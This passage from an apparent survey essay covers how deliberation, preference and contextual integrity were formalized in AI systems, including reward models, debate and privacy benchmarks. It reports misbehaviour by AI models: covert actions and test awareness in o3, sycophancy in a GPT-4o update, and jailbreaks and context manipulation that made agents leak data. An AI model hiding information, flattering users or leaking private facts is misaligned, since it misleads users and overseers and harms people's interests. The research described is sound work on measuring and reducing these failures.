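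Taiwan's government used Polis in 2015 to consult the public on Uber. Officials and companies then discussed the results at a broadcast meeting, where most of the exchange of reasons took place. Several points of agreement, such as insurance for passengers, went into the new rules. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, cast more than a million votes on ideas for its future. The local government wanted the results for its long-term planning but had no obligation to follow them.

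**Community Notes** is the program that lets users of X, formerly Twitter, attach corrections and context to posts. Volunteers write the notes and other volunteers rate them, and a formula decides which ones everybody sees. It predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n*:

predicted rating = μ + *i*(*u*) + *i*(*n*) + *f*(*u*) × *f*(*n*)

Here 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, μ is a baseline, and *i*(*u*) is how generous the rater is. The two *f* values are positions on a scale that the program works out from the ratings, without anyone labeling users as left or right. If a user and a note are on the same side, the product of their *f* values is positive and raises the prediction. The remaining term, *i*(*n*), is the approval that generosity and taking sides don't explain. In the basic version, X shows a note if *i*(*n*) is at least 0.40.

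Suppose 90 raters have a position of +1 and 10 have −1. The baseline is 0.2, and all raters are equally generous, so *i*(*u*) is 0.

| | Helpful, camp of 90 | Helpful, camp of 10 | Helpful, everyone | *f*(*n*) | *i*(*n*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |

Note A would win a vote, but only Note B appears. (The real program also penalizes large values, which makes it more cautious.)

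A 2025 study by Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found that once a post on X had a note, people reposted it about half as often as they otherwise would have. But most reposting happens before a note appears, so notes reduced a post's total reposts by only a little over a tenth. By 2025, fewer than one in ten proposed notes had qualified. That year, Meta adopted X's published formula for its own notes in the United States, after ending its fact-checking program there. Tessler and colleagues suggest combining notes with the Habermas Machine's approach, and cite early evidence that a similar system can write better notes.

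**Collective Constitutional AI** used Polis to gather principles for training a language model. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what the principles should be. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, selected statements that had support across the opinion groups, and reworded them as principles. About half of the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public version was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less social bias on a standard test.

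The project had a small effect on Anthropic's products. The public model remained an experiment, but the company added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3 in 2024. Anthropic's own staff wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts. Cohen's point about exit applies here because Anthropic could take one principle and leave the rest, which means it consulted the public without sharing power with it.

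### Deliberation without citizens

OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", introduced in December 2024, trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. OpenAI first gives the model requests together with the relevant part of the policy, and the model reasons about how it applies. A second model that also has the policy grades the results. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the first model on the best examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. A further stage rewards answers that the grader rates as compliant.

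The method teaches rules well. OpenAI reported that o1 was harder to trick than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research used a version of the method to discourage covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user. In their tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained models also recognized more often that they were being tested, which may account for some of the improvement.

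This keeps little of the political concept except the weighing of reasons. Only one party deliberates, and it can't contest the policy it applies. But people also "deliberate" alone when they think before acting, so the name isn't a misreading of Habermas.

In *debate*, models do exchange arguments. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models defend opposing answers, each trying to expose the other's errors, and a less knowledgeable judge picks a winner. The idea is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

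The debaters have assigned sides and argue to win, which Habermas would call strategic action. Only the judge can be persuaded, so debate resembles a trial more than a citizens' assembly. In another version of debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues found in 2025 that a majority vote on the first answers produced most of the improvement usually credited to the discussion.

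### Deliberation on the four questions

**Structure.** The parts of the theory ended up in different systems:

| | Do the parties answer each other? | Can they change position? | Who sets the question or rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | No, each comments on a joint draft | Yes | The organizers |
| Polis | No, they vote on each other's statements | Yes, but the method doesn't need it | The organizers, though participants add statements |
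| Community Notes | No, they rate notes | Yes, but the method doesn't need it | The platform |
| Deliberative alignment | There is only one party | It can revise its answer but not the policy | The developer |
| Debate among models | Yes | Only the judge | The researchers |

The Habermas Machine and Polis give each participant an equal vote, but neither gives participants authority over what happens next. In the political theories, that authority is part of what makes a decision the participants' own.

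**Validity.** Endorsement is a good measure of whether people accept a text, but not of whether they reasoned together. Researchers could apply the Discourse Quality Index to the opinions and critiques, but its scales for interruption and respect toward counterarguments would have little to measure when nobody replies. The Community Notes score measures approval across camps, and the notes that pass tend to be accurate. In a 2024 study, medical experts rated about 97% of a sample of notes on Covid vaccines entirely accurate. The score is worse at finding all the accurate notes, because a true correction that one camp dislikes may never qualify.

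Tessler and colleagues warn that maximizing endorsement in very large groups could produce short, bland statements. They suggest splitting 1,000 people into 100 groups of ten and combining the results in stages, which nobody had tested at that scale. They also assume that people describe their views sincerely, although someone who learned how the system works could exaggerate to move the statement closer to their own view. Community Notes now faces a similar problem. X began letting AI systems write notes in 2025, and researchers working with the program have proposed training these systems on the ratings. They acknowledge that this could teach models to write persuasive but wrong notes.

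The systems in widest use involve the least discussion. Community Notes affects what millions of people see, and OpenAI has used deliberative alignment in its commercial models. Polis has informed some government decisions, mainly where officials had arranged to respond to the results. The Habermas Machine, which comes closest to a citizens' assembly, is still an experiment.

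## Preference in choice theory and in reward models

The Habermas Machine's reward model predicts how each participant would rank the machine's drafts. Developers of chat assistants use a cruder kind of reward model, which pools many people's choices between pairs of answers into one score per answer. The formula that turns choices into scores is much older than chat assistants, and psychologists, statisticians and economists have all used it for different purposes.

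### Measuring without a ruler

A teacher can usually tell which of two handwriting samples is better, but has no instrument for measuring how good either one is. The teacher may also give a different answer about the same pair next week. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), turned that inconsistency into a measurement. Each sample gives the judge an impression that varies around a typical value. Two samples of similar quality will often change places, and two very different ones rarely will, so the share of judgments in favor of one sample indicates how far apart they are. In the simplest case, where all impressions vary equally and independently,

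distance = 1.41 × *x*

Here *x* is the share of the time that a judge prefers the first sample, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve. Distance is measured in units of the spread of a single impression. If the judge prefers the first sample 84% of the time, *x* is 1.

Thurstone's law of comparative judgment requires the researcher to first specify what the judge is comparing, such as weight or excellence. The law also describes a single judge. Thurstone thought it safe to pool a group's judgments of handwriting only if the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features.

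In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a simpler formula, which Ernst Zermelo had already used to rate chess players. Each item has a positive "worth" *w*, and

P(A beats B) = *w*(A) / (*w*(A) + *w*(B))

Bradley became interested in the problem through taste tests, where people judge best if they compare only a few samples at a time. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, also gives a test of whether groups agree before anyone pools their answers. In an example from 1952, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, tasting each pair of diets five times:

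| | Times judge 1 preferred it | Times judge 2 preferred it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet 1 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 20 |
| Diet 2 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 12 of 20 |
| Diet 3 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 20 |

The totals show no significant difference between the diets. But disagreement as large as the judges' would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 from an axiom about how people choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that, under this axiom, picking *x* out of three options has the same probability as first narrowing the choice to *x* and *y* and then picking *x*. The odds between two options therefore never depend on what else is available. That is sometimes wrong. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. If the city adds a blue bus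 that is otherwise identical, the axiom makes all three options equally likely, so the probability of driving falls from a half to a third, even though the commuter has no new reason not to drive.

Economists wanted to avoid psychology, so under *revealed preference*, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, they infer what people prefer from what they choose. If the choices are consistent enough, a numerical "utility" can represent them. In the 1970s Daniel McFadden added randomness to forecast decisions such as how people travel to work. In a *random utility* model, each option has a utility that everyone shares, plus a private part that varies from person to person. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) explains that this model resembles Thurstone's if the private part follows a normal distribution, and is Bradley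 and Terry's if it follows the bell-shaped Gumbel distribution.

So similar formulas can describe one person who wavers or many people who want different things. A transport planner who needs only the number of passengers can ignore the difference, but it matters a good deal to someone who uses the scores to decide what everybody gets.

### From taste tests to reward models

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding what it does well, but for many tasks nobody can write down a suitable reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) learned the reward from human comparisons. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, then watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip in each pair. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do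 a backflip, and people judged less than 1% of what the program did.

Write *r*(A) for the predicted reward of A, and let its worth be e raised to that power. Bradley and Terry's formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

The reward model learns by minimizing the loss

loss = −average of log P(chosen over rejected)

which is large when the model gave a low probability to the choice a person made. Contractors could also call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or say that they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. The researchers also assumed that contractors answered at random 10% of the time. They were treating disagreement as error, which is reasonable when the question is which clip shows the better backflip.

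In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used the method to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors compared answers, and any two of them agreed roughly 73% of the time. A newer method, direct preference optimization, trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this leaves the problem of combining people's preferences unsolved, because the method includes no theory of whose preferences count.

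### What a 55% majority teaches the model

Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B, and 55 choose A. If *P* is the model's predicted probability of A, the loss is

−0.55 × log *P* − 0.45 × log(1 − *P*)

This is lowest when *P* is 0.55. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds, so the reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

Two very different groups could have cast these votes. In one, everybody is nearly indifferent and would pick A 55% of the time. In the other, 55 people always want A and 45 always want B, perhaps because A takes a side on abortion and B doesn't. The gap is 0.20 either way. Recruiting more raters wouldn't separate the groups, but showing everyone the same pair twice would, since only about half of the indifferent raters would repeat their first choice and all of the committed ones would. *AI Alignment From Social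 Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys proofs that one comparison per rater can't distinguish universal indifference from an even split between strong opponents. Two comparisons per rater can be enough to recover the mix of opinions, under some assumptions about its structure.

The next stage of training can magnify the gap. Developers maximize the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. In the ideal solution, the odds of answering A instead of B are the original odds multiplied by e^(β × gap), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained one behaves like this:

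| β | Share of A among the two answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

At 1, the assistant gives each answer as often as its raters chose it, but at 20 it almost never gives the answer that 45% of them chose. That does no harm if the raters were nearly indifferent, but in the divided group it lets a slim majority decide almost every response.

### Pooled raters and the Borda count

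In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define "hidden context" as anything that affects raters' choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that a flexible enough reward model, trained on unlimited data pooled across hidden contexts, ranks answers by their *Borda count*. This voting rule scores each option by how often it beats another option picked at random.

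Other rules can give other winners. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters:

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 4 |
| A, then C, then B | 4 |
| B, then C, then A | 9 |
| C, then A, then B | 4 |
| C, then B, then A | 2 |

The Borda count picks C, and so would a reward model trained on these voters' comparisons. C has the fewest first-place votes, and 13 of the 23 voters prefer B to C, but few voters rank C last. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C and then elects A. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, picks B.

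The majorities in this example also form a cycle, with most voters preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. No single score can represent a cycle, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this limitation as a reason to drop the score. Nash learning from human feedback is one method that drops it. It trains the model to vary its answers so that no alternative beats it on average. For these voters, the model would give B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%.

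The Borda count is also sensitive to duplicates. If the options include a paraphrase of C that voters can't tell apart from the original, B overtakes C because B's majority over C now counts twice. The choice between car and bus goes wrong for a similar reason. Language models often produce paraphrases, so the winner can depend on which answers a developer sampled. Halpern and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers with many close neighbors, but this requires a definition of "close".

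Pooling also loses the strength of preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Suppose that 80% of them find a mention of the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students, slightly annoying (−1 point), while the other 20% gain 10 points from it. Mentioning the grant raises average usefulness by 1.2 points. But 80% of the comparisons go against it, so the reward model scores a response that mentions the grant 1.39 lower than one that doesn't. The researchers acknowledge that following the most intense preferences is also risky, because a small group with extreme wishes could dominate.

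They found hidden context in real data as well. A public dataset from Anthropic combines comparisons of which answer is more helpful with comparisons of which is less harmful. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer:

| Training data | Scored the harmful answer to a jailbreak higher | Picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
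|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row predicts a range of possible scores for each answer, and the researchers judged answers by the low end of that range. An answer that one set of raters would love and the other would reject therefore scores badly. This method nearly halved the jailbreak rate but lowered helpfulness by two points.

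### Reasons, time and the choice of raters

A comparison doesn't record why the rater made it. Someone who picks A because it is kinder and someone who picks it because it is shorter produce the same label. The rater is often a contractor who judges responses to a stranger's request without knowing what the stranger needed the answer for or what happened next. This missing context is one plausible reason preference optimization made models worse at choosing when to ask clarifying questions.

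The formula also doesn't account for change over time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning was built for stable rewards, while human preferences drift with experience. Some researchers therefore propose training on histories of interaction instead. Conitzer and colleagues report that developers have recruited raters through Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI, and suggest choosing raters more like the members of a citizens' assembly.

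### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell people they are right at the expense of accuracy or of their own interests. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that raters in existing data were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's stated views. People sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and reward models sometimes scored the sycophantic answer higher. Optimizing against a reward model increased some forms of sycophancy but not others.

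The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it and the standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good.

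This was the company's early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The users' approval is more informative, because it was a real, correctly measured preference for a model that OpenAI soon judged to be bad for them. In an earlier statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up also doesn't meet Thurstone's first condition, because nobody has told the user what to judge. It could mean that the answer was accurate or pleasant to read.

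Later experiments had similar results. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. When participants discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model, they became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. A larger or more representative group of raters would not solve this, since most people share the preference for sycophantic answers.

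### Better voting or a different target

One response is to keep combining preferences but do it deliberately. Conitzer and colleagues want developers to borrow from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. Raters could be a representative sample or delegates elected by the affected people. They could approve several answers, rank them or comment in their own words. On a controversial question, the system could learn to list a few answers that together represent the group. But Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings satisfies a short list of mild conditions unless one person dictates the result. People therefore still have to choose among imperfect methods, as they do with the fairness metrics.

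Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preference is the wrong target even with a single user. People construct preferences from values and reasons, which an ordering of two options leaves out, and sometimes they can't construct one. Someone choosing between a democracy where they risk poverty and a secure country without political freedom may neither prefer one nor be indifferent, but a reward model ranks the two anyway. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, including the assistant's own influence, and it is unclear whether the assistant should then serve the old preferences or the new ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward scores for narrow tasks such as planning a trip. For general assistants, they would replace preference with standards for the role, negotiated by the people affected, such as helping someone think through a hard choice without pretending to know the answer.

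They also argue that existing training is closer to this proposal than its name suggests. A rater who decides which answer follows the instructions better is applying a standard, and the comparison is only evidence of what that standard requires. This describes paid raters with written guidelines quite well, but it doesn't describe thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The proposal leaves part of the old problem in place, because people disagree about what a good assistant would do, and someone has to choose a version.

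Defenders of the simplification can point to its results. People recognize a good answer much more easily than they can define one, and a comparison takes seconds. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This evaluation also relied on raters' preferences, but anyone who used both kinds of model could see that InstructGPT followed instructions, while GPT-3 often just continued the text. Raters mostly agree on whether an answer follows instructions, so pooling their preferences loses little. The defense is much weaker for political questions, personal advice and anything else on which raters are divided or easily flattered.

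### Principles and rubrics by 2026

In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a model does some of the work of human raters. It estimates which of two answers better fits a written set of principles, called a constitution, and that estimate becomes a label for training a reward model. The reward model is therefore still trained on comparisons. Halpern and colleagues add that writing a constitution is itself a way of combining people's preferences, and that someone must still decide what to do when principles conflict.

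Where software can check an answer, developers may not need comparisons. The Chinese company DeepSeek used automatic checks to train its R1 model, released in January 2025, on mathematics and programming, but still used preference-based reward models for general helpfulness. *Rubrics* extend checking to questions without a single right answer. A rubric is a list of criteria, such as "tells the patient to call an ambulance", written for one request. A second model checks which criteria the answer meets. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria. Other researchers have used rubrics as rewards in training. A rubric records some of the reasons for a judgment that a comparison leaves out. But someone has to decide how many points each criterion is worth, and the total is again a single score.

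These methods have supplemented comparisons more than replaced them. In its 2025 account, OpenAI said its reward signals included correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written Model Spec and whether users like the answer. In June 2026, Halpern and colleagues still described pairwise comparison as the typical form of human feedback. Developers seldom publish how much weight they give each signal, so outsiders can't measure the shift.

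### Preference on the four questions

Reward models keep the ordering of options and the randomness of choice. They lose the intensity of preferences, the reasons for them, changes of mind and the option of saying that two things can't be compared. Early theorists also specified what people were judging and checked that they agreed before pooling their judgments, but reward modeling usually omits both precautions.

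**Validity.** A reward score is a fairly good measure of which answer raters would pick, but a worse measure of what is good for users, as the GPT-4o update showed. On divisive questions, the score doesn't show whether anyone holds the average view.

**Behavior under optimization.** Preference has some of the best-documented failures among these cases, including padded answers, sycophancy and small majorities that turn into near-uniform behavior. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences, although their evidence is a theorem and not observations of raters doing so.

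By the spring of 2025, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. None of the other formalized concepts has shaped a product that so many people use directly, and few have lost more of their original meaning than preference has. Measured preference also influenced management decisions. OpenAI released the April update to GPT‑4o because users approved of it, despite its own testers' doubts.

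## Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, in rules and benchmarks

How private a piece of information is depends on who will receive it. A person may tell a doctor something that they hide from their employer. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who works on information technology, developed this idea into a theory called contextual integrity in a 2004 article and a later book, *Privacy in Context*. The theory defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of its social context, such as health care, education or friendship. In 2006 Nissenbaum and several computer scientists expressed part of the theory in formal logic, and researchers now use the theory to test AI assistants.

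### Five parameters and a way to judge the norms

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the *transmission principle*. The transmission principle is the terms on which the information passes, such as in confidence, with consent or as the law requires.

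Leaving out a parameter can hide what has changed. On an ordinary street, people can see who is looking at them. A camera removes that reciprocity, which is a transmission principle. People who defend street cameras leave this out when they point out that any passerby can see the same things.

The second half of the theory is a way to judge the norms themselves. A broken norm is only a first sign of a violation, because some new flows are beneficial. The next step is to ask whose interests the flow serves or harms, how it affects values such as fairness and political freedom, and whether it helps the context achieve its purposes.

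Suppose a clinic has diagnosed a patient with epilepsy and passes the diagnosis on:

| Recipient and terms | Does the flow follow the norms? | Judged by the purposes of health care |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's new doctor, in confidence, for treatment | Yes | No need to go further |
| The patient's employer, without the patient's knowledge | No | Patients who fear this may lie to doctors or stay away, so the norm should stand |
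| A university researcher, with the name removed, without asking the patient | Perhaps no settled norm exists | The study may help future patients, but it could also put people off seeking care |

Nissenbaum discusses doctors and employers in much this way. The researcher's case resembles another of hers, in which public-health officials need patients' records to trace a disease. The purposes of health care may then outweigh the patient's wishes. The *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* at privaci.info calls a flow that no existing norm covers a "lacuna".

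The theory favors established norms until someone has done this evaluation. Nissenbaum expects critics to object that norms often become established because they suit the powerful, and she hopes the evaluation will expose such cases. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis argues that the theory would favor corporations that want more data if it were used as a legal standard. The theory's answer to both objections depends on the evaluation.

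### A rule that software can check

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) formalized "some aspects" of the theory in temporal logic, which can express the order of events, so a norm can depend on what someone did earlier or must do later. *Positive* norms permit a flow under some condition, and *negative* norms forbid it unless a condition holds. A flow complies if it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm that applies. For example, HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, lets a clinic share records for treatment but usually requires the patient's authorization to share a therapist's notes. The paper's formal language could express many of the privacy rules in HIPAA and in American laws on financial data (GLBA) and children's data online (COPPA).

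In 2011 Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, extended the logic to cover all of GLBA's privacy provisions and HIPAA's Privacy Rule. They illustrate it with a simplified rule. One organization may send a patient's health information to another only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has already consented. In slightly shortened notation:

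send(*a*, *b*, *m*, *t*) ∧ health(*m*, *q*) → [doctor(*b*, *q*, *t*) ∧ purpose(*m*, treatment)] ∨ ∃*s* < *t*: consent(*q*, *m*, *s*)

Here *a* sends message *m* to *b* at time *t*, and *m* contains health information about patient *q*. The arrow means "only if", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and the last part means that *q* consented at some earlier time *s*. The formula includes all five parameters, and the purpose and the consent are its transmission principles.

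Under this rule, the clinic may send the epilepsy diagnosis to the new doctor, but it needs the patient's consent to send it to the employer or the researcher. Lawmakers can add a separate clause for research, as HIPAA does, though the logic gives them no reason to add one for researchers and not for employers.

To check for violations, a program goes through an organization's records, marks each condition as true, false or unknown, and returns the part of the rule it could not settle. A database may show who was whose doctor on a given day and when a patient consented, though it could still be wrong, like the records of the personal agents that logged ignored proposals as confirmed. A human auditor has to judge whether the purpose was treatment. Auditors also have to judge beliefs, because HIPAA lets a hospital tell the police about a death if it suspects a crime. A second program advises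 the auditors on how often to make these checks.

The logic has no term for a context's purpose, such as the purpose of health care, and later researchers have tried to add one. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) includes a context's purposes in its formal definition of a context. CPS-VO's *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* (2023), a note on a project by Michael Tschantz and Nissenbaum, reports progress on how a context's purpose can justify its norms, but more work was needed on how contexts form and what determines their purposes.

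### The 2017 review

*Context, Causality, and Information Flow* (Benthall 2018) reprints a 2017 review, written with Seda Gürses and Nissenbaum, of 20 computer-science papers that used the theory. The review's main finding is that the papers did not engage with the part of the theory for judging norms and took their standards from elsewhere. By its coding, 11 papers relied on what users prefer or expect, six on a list of threats, five on laws or other policies, and four on letting users work out the norms through the system. Some papers used more than one of these.

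Eleven of the 20 papers also changed the meaning of "context" from Nissenbaum's, a sphere of social life with its own purposes, to a set of facts about a situation. In one of them, Primal Wijesekera and colleagues gave 36 people Android phones that logged every app request for protected data. The phones recorded 27 million requests in a week, three-quarters of them from apps that the user couldn't see at the time. In this study, context meant such things as whether the screen was on. Those facts are useful for deciding when to ask the user's permission, but they don't settle whether a health app should know where its users are.

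Benthall and co-authors partly blame the theory. It offered little guidance for a social network where people talk to relatives, friends and colleagues on the same site, under norms that can conflict, so engineers had to improvise. In one design, a software agent learned each group's norms from the topics its members usually discussed, and warned users before they posted something out of place. Such an agent can wrongly warn users about an appropriate topic that the group seldom discusses.

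Nissenbaum also credits Datta's work on formalizing the theory with sharpening it, and has come close to accepting Datta's proposed sixth parameter, how the recipient uses the information. A company can get around restrictions on data flow by buying the firm that holds the data, but a rule about use would still apply after the takeover.

### Testing assistants and agents

Language models led many more people to use the theory. In 2023 Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues published ConfAIde, a set of tests ranging from rating how sensitive a fact is to writing up a meeting without revealing a secret that only some participants knew. In contexts where people would not have revealed private information, GPT-4 revealed it 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%.

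Other researchers took their norms from statutes. *GoldCoin* (2024) describes flows in symbols much like those of the 2006 logic. In one example, a doctor sends a patient's blood test results to another doctor for treatment planning, which HIPAA permits.

*MPCI-Bench* (2026) describes newer tests that examine what models do as well as what they judge to be appropriate. A model may label a diagnosis confidential and still put it in an email. Memory adds to the risk. In CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark by Mireshghallah and others, an assistant has more than 100 facts about a user in memory. Each fact is needed for some tasks but should not be revealed in others. GPT-5 had improperly revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran the same prompts five times, the figure rose to 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts each time.

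An assistant that never shares anything would get a perfect score on a test that counts only leaks. *Capable but Careless* (2026) therefore tests agents that work across several applications and must share some information while withholding the rest.

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce leaks. In *Privacy in Action* (2025), Wang and colleagues had models identify and judge each information flow before acting. Leaks fell from 33% to 8% for GPT-4o and from 36% to 7% for DeepSeek-R1, and the models remained about as helpful. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) has an agent consider, while planning, who will receive the information and what they could infer from it. This cut privacy failures at individual steps by 53–80% but made the agents less useful, to a degree that varied by model.

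Many rules about types of information don't cover what a recipient can infer, and the attention to inference addresses this gap. If an agent tells an employer about a monthly appointment at an epilepsy clinic, the employer can work out the diagnosis even though the agent didn't send it.

Models can also be trained to disclose information appropriately, and the dissertation *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) rewards them for doing so. Larger models generally did better and transferred more of what they had learned to other benchmarks. The reward relied on matching keywords, so a check for "epilepsy" would miss "she can't drive because of her seizures". The dissertation recommends replacing or supplementing keyword matching with rubrics or specialized reward models, and adding more examples labeled by people.

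### Is this still contextual integrity?

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, checked nine works from 2023 and 2024, including ConfAIde and GoldCoin, against the theory's four main claims:

| Claim | Works that meet it |
|---|---|
| Privacy is appropriate flow | 1 of 9 |
| Appropriate flows follow the norms of a social context | 0 of 9 |
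| Five parameters describe a flow | 7 of 9 |
| The norms themselves need an ethical evaluation | 0 of 9 |

Most of the nine papers treated privacy as something other than contextual integrity, such as preventing leaks of sensitive data or sharing as little as possible. They used substitutes for norms, mainly statutes and people's opinions. One paper relied on eight annotators, and another on some of its own authors.

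These substitutes can give the wrong answer. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy. American doctors must report certain infectious diseases to the authorities, which many patients might call inappropriate. A benchmark based on a survey could therefore penalize a model for a disclosure that protects public health.

Nissenbaum's own writing partly justifies the nine works. The 2019 article allows readers to accept its first claims without the later ones, and to drop a parameter when the setting makes it obvious. Some ConfAIde questions used only three parameters, but they came from a survey that Nissenbaum had co-written and deliberately simplified. The 2006 paper used statutes as its standard. A benchmark also needs an answer key, so someone has to settle the norms before the test begins.

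Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that parts of the framework are useful on their own, and ask researchers to be careful about what they claim. That seems right, because passing a HIPAA test shows only that a model can apply HIPAA. This is valuable in a hospital, but it doesn't show that the model's disclosures are appropriate in cases that the law doesn't cover or where the law is wrong.

### Contextual integrity on the four questions

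The five parameters have survived formalization unusually well. Nissenbaum had in effect described each information flow as a form with five blanks, which is easy to turn into logic. Lawmakers had already written rules for health and financial data with nearly the same structure, so researchers had existing rules to encode. Nissenbaum's participation probably helped at the start, but seven of the nine language-model works kept all five parameters without her involvement. The part of the theory used to evaluate norms has mostly disappeared. Tschantz's work suggests that mathematics can represent some of it, but people would still have to agree on what health care is for.

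**Validity.** The logic is a good measure of whether a flow complies with a written rule, if the records are accurate. The language-model tests are less reliable, even as measures of whether a model's answers match the test's own answer key. A model's judgment of the same flow can change when researchers reword the question or reorder the possible answers, and none of the nine works controlled for either.

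**Behavior under optimization.** Pressure to prevent leaks can make an assistant withhold information a task requires, and a reward based on keywords can teach it to avoid certain words. Outsiders can also manipulate the context. In a 2024 study, Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues had a third party misrepresent the situation to an agent built on Google's Gemini Ultra, and the share of user data the agent protected fell from 94% to 45%. The share was 97% for a version in which a separate model first removed all data the task did not need.

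The theory has influenced policy language more clearly than it has changed decisions. In 2012 the White House included "Respect for Context" among seven principles for consumer privacy, but Congress never enacted them. Datta and colleagues tested their audit program on simulated records, and most work on language models uses invented users and tasks.

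## What the cases share and where they differ

Like contextual integrity, the other six concepts survived formalization only in part. The table compares all seven on the four questions:

| Concept | Structure kept | Validity | Under optimization | Use in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Comparisons between groups | Valid only for narrower ideas | A useless classifier can pass | Mostly in research |
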